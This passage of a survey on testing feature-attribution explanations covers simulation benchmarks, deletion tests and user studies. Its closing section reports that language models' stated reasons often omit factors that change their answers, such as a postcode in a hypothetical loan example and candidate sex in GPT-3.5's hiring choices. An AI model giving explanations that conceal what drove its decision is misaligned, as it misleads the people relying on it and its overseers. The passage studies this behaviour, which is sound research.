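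Wang and colleagues ran the new tests on 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each. They varied the number of inputs, the correlation between them, the squared terms and the interactions, with three levels of each. For every dataset they searched through several kinds of model, including boosted trees and neural networks, and kept the one that predicted best. The explanations often matched the truth well on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted accurately. Models that predicted badly couldn't be relied on for good explanations.

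Correlation between inputs caused the largest errors, while squared terms and interactions mattered little. For example, suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.99. The outcome is $2x_1$ plus noise, so $x_2$ has no effect.

| Fitted model | Share of the predictable variance it captures | Effect of $x_1$ in the model | Effect of $x_2$ in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
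| $2x_1$ | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 99.5% | 1 | 1 |
| $3x_1 - x_2$ | 99.5% | 3 | −1 |
| $2x_2$ | 98% | 0 | 2 |

With noisy data, an analyst would struggle to tell these models apart by their accuracy. Statisticians use the term Rashomon effect when many models predict about equally well but use the inputs differently. Exact SHAP values would correctly describe the model in each row, but only the first model describes the data. Neither better sampling nor dividing by the distance from the mean can make the attributions for the other three describe the data.

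These tests still define an input's true effect as its effect when the other inputs are held fixed. If half of a raise's effect on a credit score comes through higher savings, an explanation could leave out that half and get a perfect score on these tests.

### Why attributions of neural networks disagree

Attribution methods often rank the inputs of the same network differently, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Koenen and Wright argue that most of the disagreement comes from different reference values rather than from some methods being wrong. They simulated outcomes as a sum of separate effects plus noise,

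$$Y = \beta_0 + g(X_1)\beta_1 + \dots + g(X_p)\beta_p + \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is linear, linear in pieces or has jumps. In other runs the inputs were categories. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 12 inputs, repeated each setting 200 times, and calculated the correlation between each input's attributions and its true effects $g(x_j)\beta_j$ across 1,000 test cases.

A correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, so $\beta x$ and $\beta(x - \text{mean})$ score equally well, but they can rank inputs differently. Suppose two inputs each have a coefficient of 1, their means are 0 and 2, and their values in one case are 1 and 2.5. Their contributions are 1 and 2.5 when measured from zero, so the second input ranks higher. When measured from the means, the contributions are 1 and 0.5, so the first input ranks higher.

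A separate experiment used 20 inputs, only ten of which affected the outcome, and tested how well each method's ten highest-ranked inputs matched those ten. It had 500 repetitions.

| Methods | Score for a linear effect $\beta x$ | Do scores follow the true effects? | Do they find the relevant inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | $\beta$ | No, correlations scatter around zero | Almost perfectly for linear effects |
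| Gradient times input | $\beta x$ | Well for linear effects, worse for others | Poorly for non-linear effects |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, measured from the mean | $\beta(x - \text{mean})$ | Yes | Less well than DeepSHAP |
| DeepSHAP and expected gradients, which average over many references | $\beta(x - \text{mean})$ | Yes, including weak effects | Most reliably overall |

DeepLIFT is the single-reference method on which DeepSHAP is built.

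Koenen and Wright conclude that plain gradients are unsuitable for attributing effects. That's true if the effect is $\beta x$, the contribution of the input's current value. But the correct gradient of a linear effect is $\beta$ for every case, and a constant can't correlate with anything, so a correct gradient can't score well on their correlation test. The gradient is the better choice in this setting for someone who wants to know what one more unit of the input would do. SHAP-type methods do best when $\beta x$ is counted as the truth, whereas SHAP got signs wrong when Wang and colleagues compared it with $\beta$.

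When Koenen and Wright left the inputs unscaled, or scaled them so that zero was no longer an average value, methods that use zero as the baseline got worse as the effects became more complex. Using the mean as the baseline fixed this for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. For inputs with two categories, gradients often had strong negative correlations with the true effects, probably because the network behaves oddly between and beyond 0 and 1, the only values these inputs take in the data.

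Koenen and Wright acknowledge that the simulations have no correlated inputs and no interactions. For additive functions, SHAP and integrated gradients provably agree with each other and with the removal effect when they use the same reference. The experiments therefore show that practical estimators and trained networks come close to this agreement, but not that the methods would still agree if inputs interacted.

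### A chaotic system with known equations

A physical system with known equations offers a harder test, because its variables do interact. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, used the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified model of convection that meteorologists often use to study chaos:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

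The state $(x, y, z)$ traces a shape like a butterfly's wings, circling in one lobe and then crossing to the other. Near the crossing, tiny differences in the starting point determine which lobe comes next. Higgs and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it achieved an $R^2$ of 0.9999.

Three sets of true values were computed from the equations without using the network. They are based on $J_{ji}$, the derivative of the future value of variable $j$ with respect to the present value of variable $i$. Weather forecasters have long calculated such derivatives with tangent-linear models.

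| True value | Formula | Methods it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | $J_{ji}$ | Gradients |
| Sensitivity times state | $x_i\,J_{ji}$ | Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Sensitivity added up along a path from the mean state $x'$ | $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 J_{ji}\,d\alpha$ | Integrated gradients, SHAP |

Here, unlike in most cases, the effect of an input with the others held fixed is also its total causal effect. The three inputs describe the same moment, so changing $x$ now can't change $y$ or $z$ now. It can change $y$ and $z$ later, but $J$ already includes the effects of those later changes.

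Higgs and colleagues compared attribution methods with true values at 500 points on the butterfly. The signs agreed 90 to 100 percent of the time when the true values were for the method's own family, and 65 to 76 percent of the time when they were for a different family. The correlation between magnitudes dropped more sharply, from 0.86 to 0.99 for the same family to 0.19 to 0.33 for a different one, excluding one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation that discards negative contributions. Both comparisons used the same network, points and physics, so the drop comes from the difference in definition.

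The network forecast worst in the unstable corridor between the lobes. More surprisingly, six of the seven methods agreed best with the matching true values where nearby trajectories spread apart most unevenly, which is typical of that corridor. The explanations were worse inside the stable lobes, even though the forecasts there were better. Higgs and colleagues explain that small errors don't grow in the lobes, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities there and still forecast well.

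The same thing can happen with a single input. The function $0.01\sin(100x)$ stays within 0.01 of zero, so a network that always outputs 0 predicts it closely. But the network's slope is 0 everywhere, while the function's slope varies between −1 and 1.

Part of the pattern may come from how Higgs and colleagues measured the error. They compared the direction of each set of attributions with the direction of the true values. An error of fixed size changes the direction less when the true values are large, and sensitivities tend to be large where trajectories separate. Still, the network's almost perfect $R^2$ did not guarantee correct effects everywhere.

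### Molecular networks with hand-set weights

All these simulations use a trained network, which may not have learned the true effects, so a wrong attribution could come from the network or from the attribution method. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network detects a particular group of atoms, called a motif, in a molecule.

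These are graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. In each layer, every atom sends a message along its bonds, and a message gets through only if the atoms and the bond are of the right kind. After enough layers, an atom at the right place in the motif switches on, and a final step called the readout checks whether the molecule contains any such atom. For each motif, Matuszek and colleagues tested the network on molecules that contain the motif and on more than 5 million that lack it, including many that resemble it, and found no errors.

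The correct explanation of a positive prediction is therefore the set of atoms in the motif. Matuszek and colleagues checked whether seven explanation methods ranked every atom in the motif above every atom outside it. They used two readouts, one that takes the largest activation in the molecule, which can be any positive number, and one that limits the output to between 0 and 1. The table shows the number of motifs for which each method ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule tested.

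| Method | Largest activation | Limited to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient size (saliency) | 1 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0 | 1 |
| PGExplainer | 0 | 0 |
| SubgraphX | 0 | 0 |

The last three methods were designed for graph networks. The standard is strict. One misplaced atom in thousands of molecules counts as a failure, so a method with few perfect results could still rank most atoms correctly. The slower methods were also tested on fewer molecules, at most 100 with each motif for the Shapley values and SubgraphX, compared with up to 10,000 for integrated gradients.

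The two readouts give the same yes-or-no answers but very different explanations. When the output is limited to 0–1, it is flat around a molecule that contains the motif, so gradients vanish even though removing a motif atom would change the answer. With the other readout, some atoms outside the motif raise the output without changing the answer. Crediting those atoms is arguably correct if the explanation is meant to account for the output's numerical value. Matuszek and colleagues say that this readout can unfairly confuse explainers.

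Even with the better readout, integrated gradients failed on about 15 percent of molecules for one motif and on two molecules for another. In one of those two, a carbon atom outside the motif received a higher attribution than some atoms inside it, even though changing that carbon doesn't affect the prediction. This happens because integrated gradients starts with every atom's features set to zero and increases them together to their actual values. When the features are only partly restored, the carbon outside the motif helps raise the output.

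A function of two inputs reproduces the problem. Let $m$ be a motif atom and $b$ a bystander, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present):

$$f(m, b) = \min\bigl(1,\; m(1 + b)\bigr)$$

The output is 1 when $m$ is present and 0 when it is absent, whether or not the bystander $b$ is present. But halfway along the path that integrated gradients follows, where both inputs are 0.5, the output is 0.75, and it would be only 0.5 without $b$. Integrated gradients therefore assigns a score of 0.19 to $b$ and 0.81 to $m$. The Shapley rule assigns a score of 0 to $b$ and 1 to $m$ because it only switches inputs fully on or off.

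The 0.19 is the exact integral, so taking more steps along the path wouldn't remove it. Matuszek and colleagues call such results errors of the explainer, but in this report's terms they are differences of definition. Either way, anyone who reads the score as the effect of removing an atom will be wrong.

They also built a second network for one of the motifs that makes the same predictions on real molecules but passes redundant messages between neighbouring atoms. Integrated gradients explained the original network perfectly, but for the second it spread credit over atoms outside the motif. Two networks that agree on every molecule can have different attributions because integrated gradients follows a path through inputs with partly present atoms, which no molecule contains.

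Matuszek and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to rank methods. Their networks show that a failure can happen and why, but not how often it happens in networks that people train.

### Deleting inputs and watching the output

When the true effects are unknown, researchers usually test an explanation by deletion. They rank the inputs by their attributions, replace the top ones with a neutral value, and measure how far the output drops. They take a large drop as a sign that the network relies on those inputs. Fel and colleagues used this kind of test to compare their maps of important image regions.

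There are many variants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrite eight of them in a common form and show that they ask for different things. "Faithfulness" here means that an explanation accurately reflects how the model behaves for a particular input. Write $s(x)$ for the model's score, $R$ for the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, $x^{\setminus R}$ for the case with those inputs removed, and $x^{R}$ for the case with only those inputs kept. Three of the criteria are:

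$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$
$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score after removing the important inputs, so it should be high. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those inputs, so it should be low. Infidelity, which should also be low, measures how badly the attributions $\phi$ predict the fall in the score when the case changes by a random amount $I$.

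Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a different explanation of the same prediction does best on each criterion. It has four inputs, all present, and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Infidelity is computed on these four removals, and $R$ contains the two inputs with the highest scores.

| Explanation | Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
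|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A scores better than B on infidelity, but B scores better than A on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. B also scores better than C on sufficiency, but worse on comprehensiveness. These disagreements don't come from sampling or estimation, because every number in the table is exact.

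The criteria conflict because the inputs interact. Removing input 3 lowers the prediction by 2 points and removing input 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Each criterion measures the true effect of a different change to the case. Explanation A lists the effect of removing each of the four inputs alone, so it will always do best on a test that removes one input at a time.

By the same reasoning, a deletion test can penalise a method for its definition. When a lender requires both guarantors, each has a SHAP value of ½, but removing either one changes the output by 1, so SHAP's infidelity under single removals is ¼. Scores of 1 and 1 would have an infidelity of 0, but no complete method could return them, because its scores must sum to 1.

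Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria disagree because attribution scores can be meant as a prediction of what happens when each input changes, as a ranking, or as a way to pick out a few inputs. The right test depends on which is intended. This seems right, and it determines the test for effects. If an applicant wants to know what will happen when one input changes by a certain amount, the test should make that change. That requires running the model, so the analyst could simply report the result.

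Deletion tests have another weakness. A case with missing inputs may be unlike anything in the training data, so the score might fall because the network relied on the deleted inputs or because it was not trained on images with grey holes in them. ROAR addresses this by retraining the network without the deleted inputs, but the test then measures a different network. For weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest changing physically connected variables together, so that the altered state could occur in reality.

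### From simulations to real data

How well a simulated result generalizes to real data depends on its cause. The signs of SHAP values fail for linear functions because of the SHAP formula, so they fail in the same way for a bank's linear model. Error rates generalize less reliably. The share of bad explanations in the 81 datasets depends on how strongly Wang and colleagues correlated the inputs and which coefficients they drew, and no one knows how closely those choices resemble business data.

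To check explanations when the true effects are unknown, Wang and colleagues propose training several models that predict about equally well and comparing their explanations. In their simulations, agreement between the explanations was strongly related to how well the explanations matched the data, especially for rankings. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative, as one would expect given that the models in the table above make almost the same predictions.

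Disagreement between explanations is a good reason to distrust them, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If an input is a consequence of the outcome, as some are in the FADO simulations, every accurate model may use it. All the explanations will then agree that the input matters, even though changing it does not change the outcome. Wang and colleagues accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses but say researchers should test those hypotheses by other means.

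In weather forecasting, a neural network's effects can also be checked against those of a physical model of the atmosphere. Higgs and colleagues describe two such comparisons. Analyses of a neural network and a physical model both traced the strengthening of the storm Xynthia to the same narrow band of moist air. A 2026 study found poorer agreement for GraphCast, a neural network for global forecasts. Its sensitivity to moisture was about ten times the physical model's and lacked the expected pattern upwind. The researchers had computed GraphCast's derivatives exactly, so the discrepancy came from what the network had learned or from the physical model, which only approximates the atmosphere.

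## Experiments with people who read the explanations

In most experiments, attributions have done little to help people predict what a model will do when an input changes. The clearest exception used LIME on a problem where its weights contained the answer. No published trial appears to have tested whether people do better with exact scores than with estimated ones.

### The counterfactual simulation task

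In a counterfactual simulation task, a person sees a case, the model's prediction for it and an explanation. The researcher then alters an input, and the person predicts the new output. The right answer is the model's actual output for the altered case. In forward simulation, which is usually easier, the person predicts the output for an unaltered case. Some researchers instead ask the person for a change that would produce a different output.

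The results mean little without a control group that does the task without explanations, because people can guess, rely on what they know about loans or houses, or pick up patterns from practice cases. An explanation can also reveal the model's prediction without helping people understand the model. For example, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a map that highlights the upper half of a photograph whenever the model detects a bird and the lower half otherwise.

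A common mistake is to treat the sign of a contribution as advice about which way to change an input. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) mostly understood what a chart of contributions showed, but four of them made this mistake. One reasoned that three inputs had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". That works for the loan applicant whose below-average income has a SHAP value of −2, but it fails for debt. If each unit of debt lowers the score by 3, someone who owes one unit more than average gets a SHAP value of −3 for debt, and by the same reasoning they should borrow more.

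### Scores without the answer, and answers people miss

People can fail the task because the scores don't contain the answer or because they misread scores that do. Giving the same explanations to a learning algorithm helps to distinguish these causes. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) did this for a made-up problem with two inputs. It also tested workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 20 in each group. They practised on 15 cases before the test. One of the explanations came from a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each input.

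| Explanation | People, correct | Algorithm after 16 practice cases | Algorithm after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 69.4% | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| SHAP | 41.4% | 52.5% | 64.9% |
| GAM | 45.7% | 53.5% | 63.5% |
| None | 48.6% | – | – |

The algorithm could hardly use the SHAP values even after 1,000 cases, so people's own mistakes explain little of their poor results with SHAP. The difference in definition explains the pattern better, because a LIME weight can be a slope, while SHAP and GAM scores are contributions. Computation error is an unlikely cause because two inputs have only four coalitions.

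LIME helped people a great deal, but they still scored 25 points below an algorithm with about as much practice, which suggests they had trouble reading the explanations. Their scores also varied widely. The paper labels the 28-point spread a standard error, but it must be a standard deviation, since percentages can't vary enough among 20 people to produce a standard error that large. Probably only some participants worked out how to use the weights.

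*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a language model in place of human readers. The model used SHAP values to predict whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same, and it was right 53 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, but always answering "rise" would be right 47 percent of the time.

### Heat maps of photographs

Im and colleagues recruited 43 people with machine-learning experience and excluded one who misunderstood the directions. The network predicted whether a photograph contained a bus or train. In the counterfactual task, participants saw the network's prediction for a photograph, along with a copy of the photograph in which a large rectangle was blurred. They then said whether the blur would change the prediction. They answered 12 of these questions after 32 practice examples.

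One group saw no explanations. The others saw heat maps from SmoothGrad, GradCAM or an "oracle", either during practice only or during the test as well. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and GradCAM highlights regions that matter to the network's later layers. The oracle was a set of simple rules that the researchers wrote to make the task easier. Its maps highlighted the vehicle when the network had detected one and scattered the highlights at random when it hadn't. The researchers intended these maps to teach participants that blurring can hide a vehicle the network has detected but won't make it detect a new one.

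In another task, model selection, participants judged which of two networks was more likely to classify an image correctly. One network had learned from mislabelled photographs and detected cars instead of buses and trains.

| Heat maps | Counterfactual, practice only | Counterfactual, practice and test | Selection, practice only | Selection, practice and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% | 80.0% | 48.9% |
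| GradCAM | 63.1% | 58.3% | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Oracle | 54.2% | 68.1% | 72.2% | 75.6% |

Without maps, people answered 56.9 percent of the counterfactual questions and 67.8 percent of the model selection questions correctly. No other group differed significantly from this after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference closest to significance was a drop of 19 points on the model selection questions among people who saw SmoothGrad maps during the test.

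The maps may have drawn attention away from an easy rule, that blurring didn't change negative predictions. Five of the six people without maps noticed it, compared with 3 of the 24 who saw SmoothGrad or GradCAM maps. Explanations did help people describe the networks in the selection task, where 5 of 12 oracle users mentioned the false alarms on cars, compared with 1 of 6 people without maps.

These groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit. Each had about six people and 72 counterfactual answers. Even if the answers were independent, a comparison of two such groups would reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more. Answers from the same person are probably correlated, but the study's confidence intervals are only as wide as they would be for independent answers, so the true uncertainty is likely larger.

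### LIME and SHAP compared on a neural network

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested 46 people with technical backgrounds on a network that classifies Boston homes as low, medium or high priced. Twenty-four people received LIME explanations and 22 received SHAP explanations. The researchers renamed the inputs F1 to F5, because people in a trial run had relied on what they knew about things like crime rates.

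The comprehension questions asked how input values affected the chance of a low price. SHAP users scored 13.7 on average and LIME users 11.4, but the difference wasn't significant. Participants then studied explanations of the network's outputs for three homes and predicted its output for two new ones, both of which it misclassified. SHAP users were right in 15 of 44 attempts and LIME users in 20 of 48. Random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time. Many SHAP users named the home's true class instead of the network's wrong one, so they may have been judging the home itself rather than predicting the network's output.

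Participants next saw explanations of misclassified homes and of homes near the boundary between classes. Correct predictions rose to 23 of 44 for SHAP and 31 of 48 for LIME. Jalali and colleagues conclude that such examples help, which is plausible because they show where the output changes. But participants answered the same questions about the same two homes again, and no group repeated the questions without the extra examples, so practice may account for some of the gain. The study also had no group without explanations, so it compares LIME with SHAP but doesn't show whether either helped.

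Some errors came from how the charts were drawn. The SHAP plots had long bars even when every contribution was small, so several participants thought those inputs were important. A fixed scale would prevent this mistake without changing the scores.

### Weights that people can calculate with

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reports a larger study, in which 340 people tried to simulate neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms from six inputs. The explanations were the weights of a linear stand-in for the network, the rules of a decision tree, or both. In the counterfactual task, participants had to change one input as little as possible to flip the network's prediction.

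The display of weights showed each input's value, its weight and the product of the two. The sign of the total determined the predicted class, so a careful reader could calculate the change needed in input $j$:

$$\Delta x_j = -\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{w_j}$$

In a preliminary study with 24 students, one participant divided the total, 290, by the weight for a mushroom's height, 90, and found that the height had to fall by a little more than 3.2 to bring the total below zero. Others judged the contributions by eye or repeated an earlier change, and repeating earlier changes was the least effective strategy.

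These readers had the slope, which a SHAP chart doesn't provide, as well as the contribution. But the calculation is exact only for the linear approximation. Weights helped most with the wines, where the relationships were close to linear, and rules helped most with the less linear relationships in the mushrooms. Counterfactual questions were harder than forward ones for both kinds of explanation.

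### Easy explanations and false confidence

Xuan and colleagues gave 200 people faithful explanations of transparent models, so any mistakes had to come from how people read the explanations. One statement they judged was that raising a person's body-mass index and insulin would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The correct response was "cannot infer", because the chart beside it showed only how important each input was, not the direction of its effect.

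When the explanation supported a statement, people judged the statement correctly 85 percent of the time with pictures of the decision surface, 68 percent with importance charts, and 53 percent with counterfactual explanations, which state a change that would alter the prediction. The order reversed for unsupported statements. People did best with counterfactual explanations, but even then only 39 percent recognised that they couldn't infer the answer.

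The design may exaggerate the trade-off between clarity and over-reading. "Cannot infer" was always the right response to an unsupported statement and never to a supported one. An explanation that made people more willing to answer "true" or "false" would therefore raise their scores on supported statements and lower their scores on unsupported ones, even if it didn't change their understanding. There was also no statistically significant evidence that importance charts led to more over-reading than a display of the model itself.

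Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for an "illusion of explanatory depth", the tendency to overrate one's understanding until a test exposes it. Participants played private lenders and studied 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet, with cells shaded by their SHAP values. The default predictions came from a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 took part online.

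The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 before seeing SHAP values and 4.75 afterwards. The rating fell to 3.64 after they took a test and saw their results. On average, they answered 2.66 of the 8 questions correctly and the supervised group answered 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. People had learned something about the model, but less than they thought. Everyone saw SHAP values before the test, so the study can't show how people would have scored without them.

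Experts disagreed about the same SHAP charts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what European data protection law requires from explanations. One said the charts made the model understandable, and two others thought they might mislead. Chromik and colleagues' results are a reason not to settle such disagreements by asking people how well they feel they understand the model.

### Placebo scores

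In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed some participants random numbers in an ordinary bar chart to find out how much of an apparent benefit comes from the scores themselves. Each of the 796 Mechanical Turk workers compared ten pairs of models that predicted Airbnb prices and picked the model they thought was more accurate in each pair. The researchers trained one model on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, then tested both in New York, so the New York model was always the correct choice. For ridge and lasso, which are forms of linear regression that keep weights small, the explanation was the model's weights.

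| Scores shown | Correct, 19 numerical inputs | Correct, 8 inputs added, mostly categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Random scores contain no useful information, but people who saw them still chose correctly 60 percent of the time with the larger set of inputs. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people chose the model with the smaller error on screen, which would have been correct in six of those ten pairs. SHAP's 69.5 percent is almost 20 points above a coin toss but only about 9 above random scores, which still counts in SHAP's favour. Ridge weights did worse than random scores on the same data. Choosing between models is a different skill from predicting the effect of a change, so SHAP's gain may not carry over to such predictions.

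### Professional reviewers

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested Shapley explanations on people who review a model's predictions before making a decision. Thirty-seven reviewers, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews across five datasets. They saw a risk score with one of eight versions of the Shapley value, or with no explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. The versions differed in how they filled in missing inputs.

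None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. The highest estimate had a standard error of 0.23, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Three versions clearly raised confidence, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 1.5 or 1.6. One version, which drew missing inputs uniformly from their range, had almost no effect on confidence, although Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations "consistently" increased it.

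The study used the same kind of fast approximation for all eight versions so that only the definition would vary, but the approximation was more accurate for some versions than for others. It agreed with a slower, more careful estimate on the top input 90 percent of the time when zero was the reference, 63 percent for the conditional version, and 53 percent for a version that used counterfactual cases as its reference. The last two versions also raised confidence the most. The study therefore can't fully separate the influence of the definition from that of computation error, and the results suggest that inaccurate scores can be just as reassuring as accurate ones.

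### Showing people the effect itself

A display can state what the model would predict after a change, so that people don't have to infer the effect from an attribution. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP charts with these what-if effects for QCancer, a regression tool that estimates cancer risk. The what-if effects came from Occlusion-1, a method that reports each input's removal effect, with a healthy patient as the reference.

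In one example, a 65-year-old smoker has a predicted risk of 31.9 percent. The display shows that difficulty swallowing raised it by 30.8 points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, heavy smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3, while her body-mass index lowered it by 2.2. Each effect is correct, but together they add up to 108 points, far more than the predicted risk, because the risk factors reinforce one another and their effects overlap. Someone used to attributions might add them up and conclude the tool is broken.

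The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, each saw SHAP charts and what-if effects for different patients. They rated how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it, then tried to pick the correct description of its percentages from four options. They were right only about a quarter to two-fifths of the time, compared with a quarter for guessing, and did not do significantly better with either method. Members of the public rated their understanding at 6.6 out of 10 for what-if effects in text, 5.5 for the same effects in a chart and 5.6 for SHAP charts, so they seem to have preferred the text format rather than the what-if effects themselves.

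Rago and colleagues tested whether people recognised a definition, not whether they could say what would happen if the patient had never smoked, so their results don't settle whether what-if displays are useful. The display shows what would happen, so people might answer that question correctly even if they can't define the percentages.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared importance scores, counterfactual explanations and no explanation. Some counterfactuals gave a single changed value and others gave a range. The study didn't confirm the benefits that earlier work found for single values. But participants estimated the true value for each case rather than the model's output, so a good explanation of an imperfect model could have led them to a wrong answer.

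### Testing whether exactness helps

None of these designs isolates the benefit of exact computation. Xuan and colleagues gave all participants faithful explanations, while Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gave all participants approximations. To isolate it, researchers would have to show some people exact scores and others ordinary estimates of those scores for the same cases. Such a trial is feasible for small networks, whose exact SHAP values can be computed. Other groups could see random scores, no scores, or the model's actual output after a change.

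The trial would need cases where the exact and approximate charts look different, since charts that look alike can't lead to different answers. Exact scores could help mainly where the estimate has the wrong sign or puts the inputs in the wrong order. The trial would also have to be large, because detecting a rise in accuracy from 60 to 65 percent would take roughly 1,500 independent answers per group. And if the attribution doesn't determine the effect of a change, which the impossibility theorems show is common, people could read exact scores perfectly and still answer wrongly.

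The order of tasks can also distort the results of small studies. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) asked 25 people how predictions would change under two kinds of model, but the questions about the new kind always came first. Any difference between the two could be partly due to practice or fatigue.

Large online samples reduce random error but don't make the participants resemble loan applicants or doctors. Chromik and colleagues' online participants explored the explanations for 3.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.8 minutes in supervised sessions. One-off experiments can't measure whether applicants read more carefully when their own loan is at stake, or whether analysts learn from months of feedback.

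The simulation tasks also test participants on model-only effects alone. A participant could predict every output correctly and still underestimate how much a raise would change someone's credit score once it also changes their savings.

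## Language models' stated reasons compared with measured effects

Language models can give reasons for their answers, and researchers can check those reasons by changing the prompt and running the model again. In tests of models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, these reasons helped an observer predict how the model would answer a slightly different question. But models often don't mention factors that change their answers.

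### How the test works

A language model is a neural predictor that takes a text, the prompt, and outputs a probability for each possible next word. It generates an answer by drawing one word after another, and on request the same network generates an explanation in the same way. SHAP values have to add up to the right total, but no such rule ties a written explanation to the answer.

The test has four steps:

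1. List the factors in the prompt that might matter.
2. Change one factor and leave the rest of the prompt alone.
3. Run the model many times on both prompts, and record how the probability of the answer changes. This is the model-only effect of the factor.
4. Compare the effect with the weight that the explanations give the factor, such as the share of explanations that mention it.

In a hypothetical example, a language model approves a loan application in 40 of 100 runs, and a researcher changes three factors in turn.

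| Change to the prompt | Approvals afterwards | Effect | Explanations that mention the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 70% | +30 points | 90% |
| No missed payment | 45% | +5 points | 80% |
| Different postcode | 65% | +25 points | 0% |

The explanations are right about income, overstate the missed payment and hide the postcode's effect. The correlation between the effects and the mentions is −0.23. If the postcode had no effect, the same explanations would give a correlation of 0.70. The correlation summarises the match, but the individual rows are needed to identify the postcode as the problem.

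### Concept effects in text

To measure the effect of a factor, researchers need pairs of texts that differ in that factor alone. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to write them. Workers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and trying to keep everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts in all. Five other workers rated each text from one to five stars, so researchers can measure the effect of a change on human ratings as well as on the predictions of a model, in this case BERT trained to predict the stars.

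| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues describe the two columns as well aligned. Both columns have the same order, but BERT's predictions moved about 45 percent more than human ratings when the service improved.

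They then tested six methods that estimate these effects without seeing the rewritten reviews, including a version of SHAP for concepts. A simple baseline did best overall. It finds a different real review with the desired combination of good and bad aspects and subtracts the prediction for one review from the prediction for the other. Only two of the six methods matched or beat it on any measure. The baseline had some advantage because it used labels for all four aspects, while some of its competitors did not.

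*LIBERTy* (2026) replaces the human editors with a structural causal model, which regenerates each text after a change to one concept. This is cheaper than paying editors, and the effects it measures follow from stated assumptions. CEBaB's editors held the other aspects fixed, which gives a direct effect, while a causal model can pass a change on to other concepts and so give a total effect. However, the effects hold for the causal model that the researchers designed, and real texts may come about differently.

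### Comparing effects with what explanations imply

CEBaB tested external explanation methods, while *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasons that language models give for their own answers. In the paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. With the sexes swapped and everything else unchanged, it chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30 percent of the time. None of the explanations mentioned sex. One explanation for the second version cited the older candidate's age and experience, although the model had usually passed over the same candidate when described as a man.

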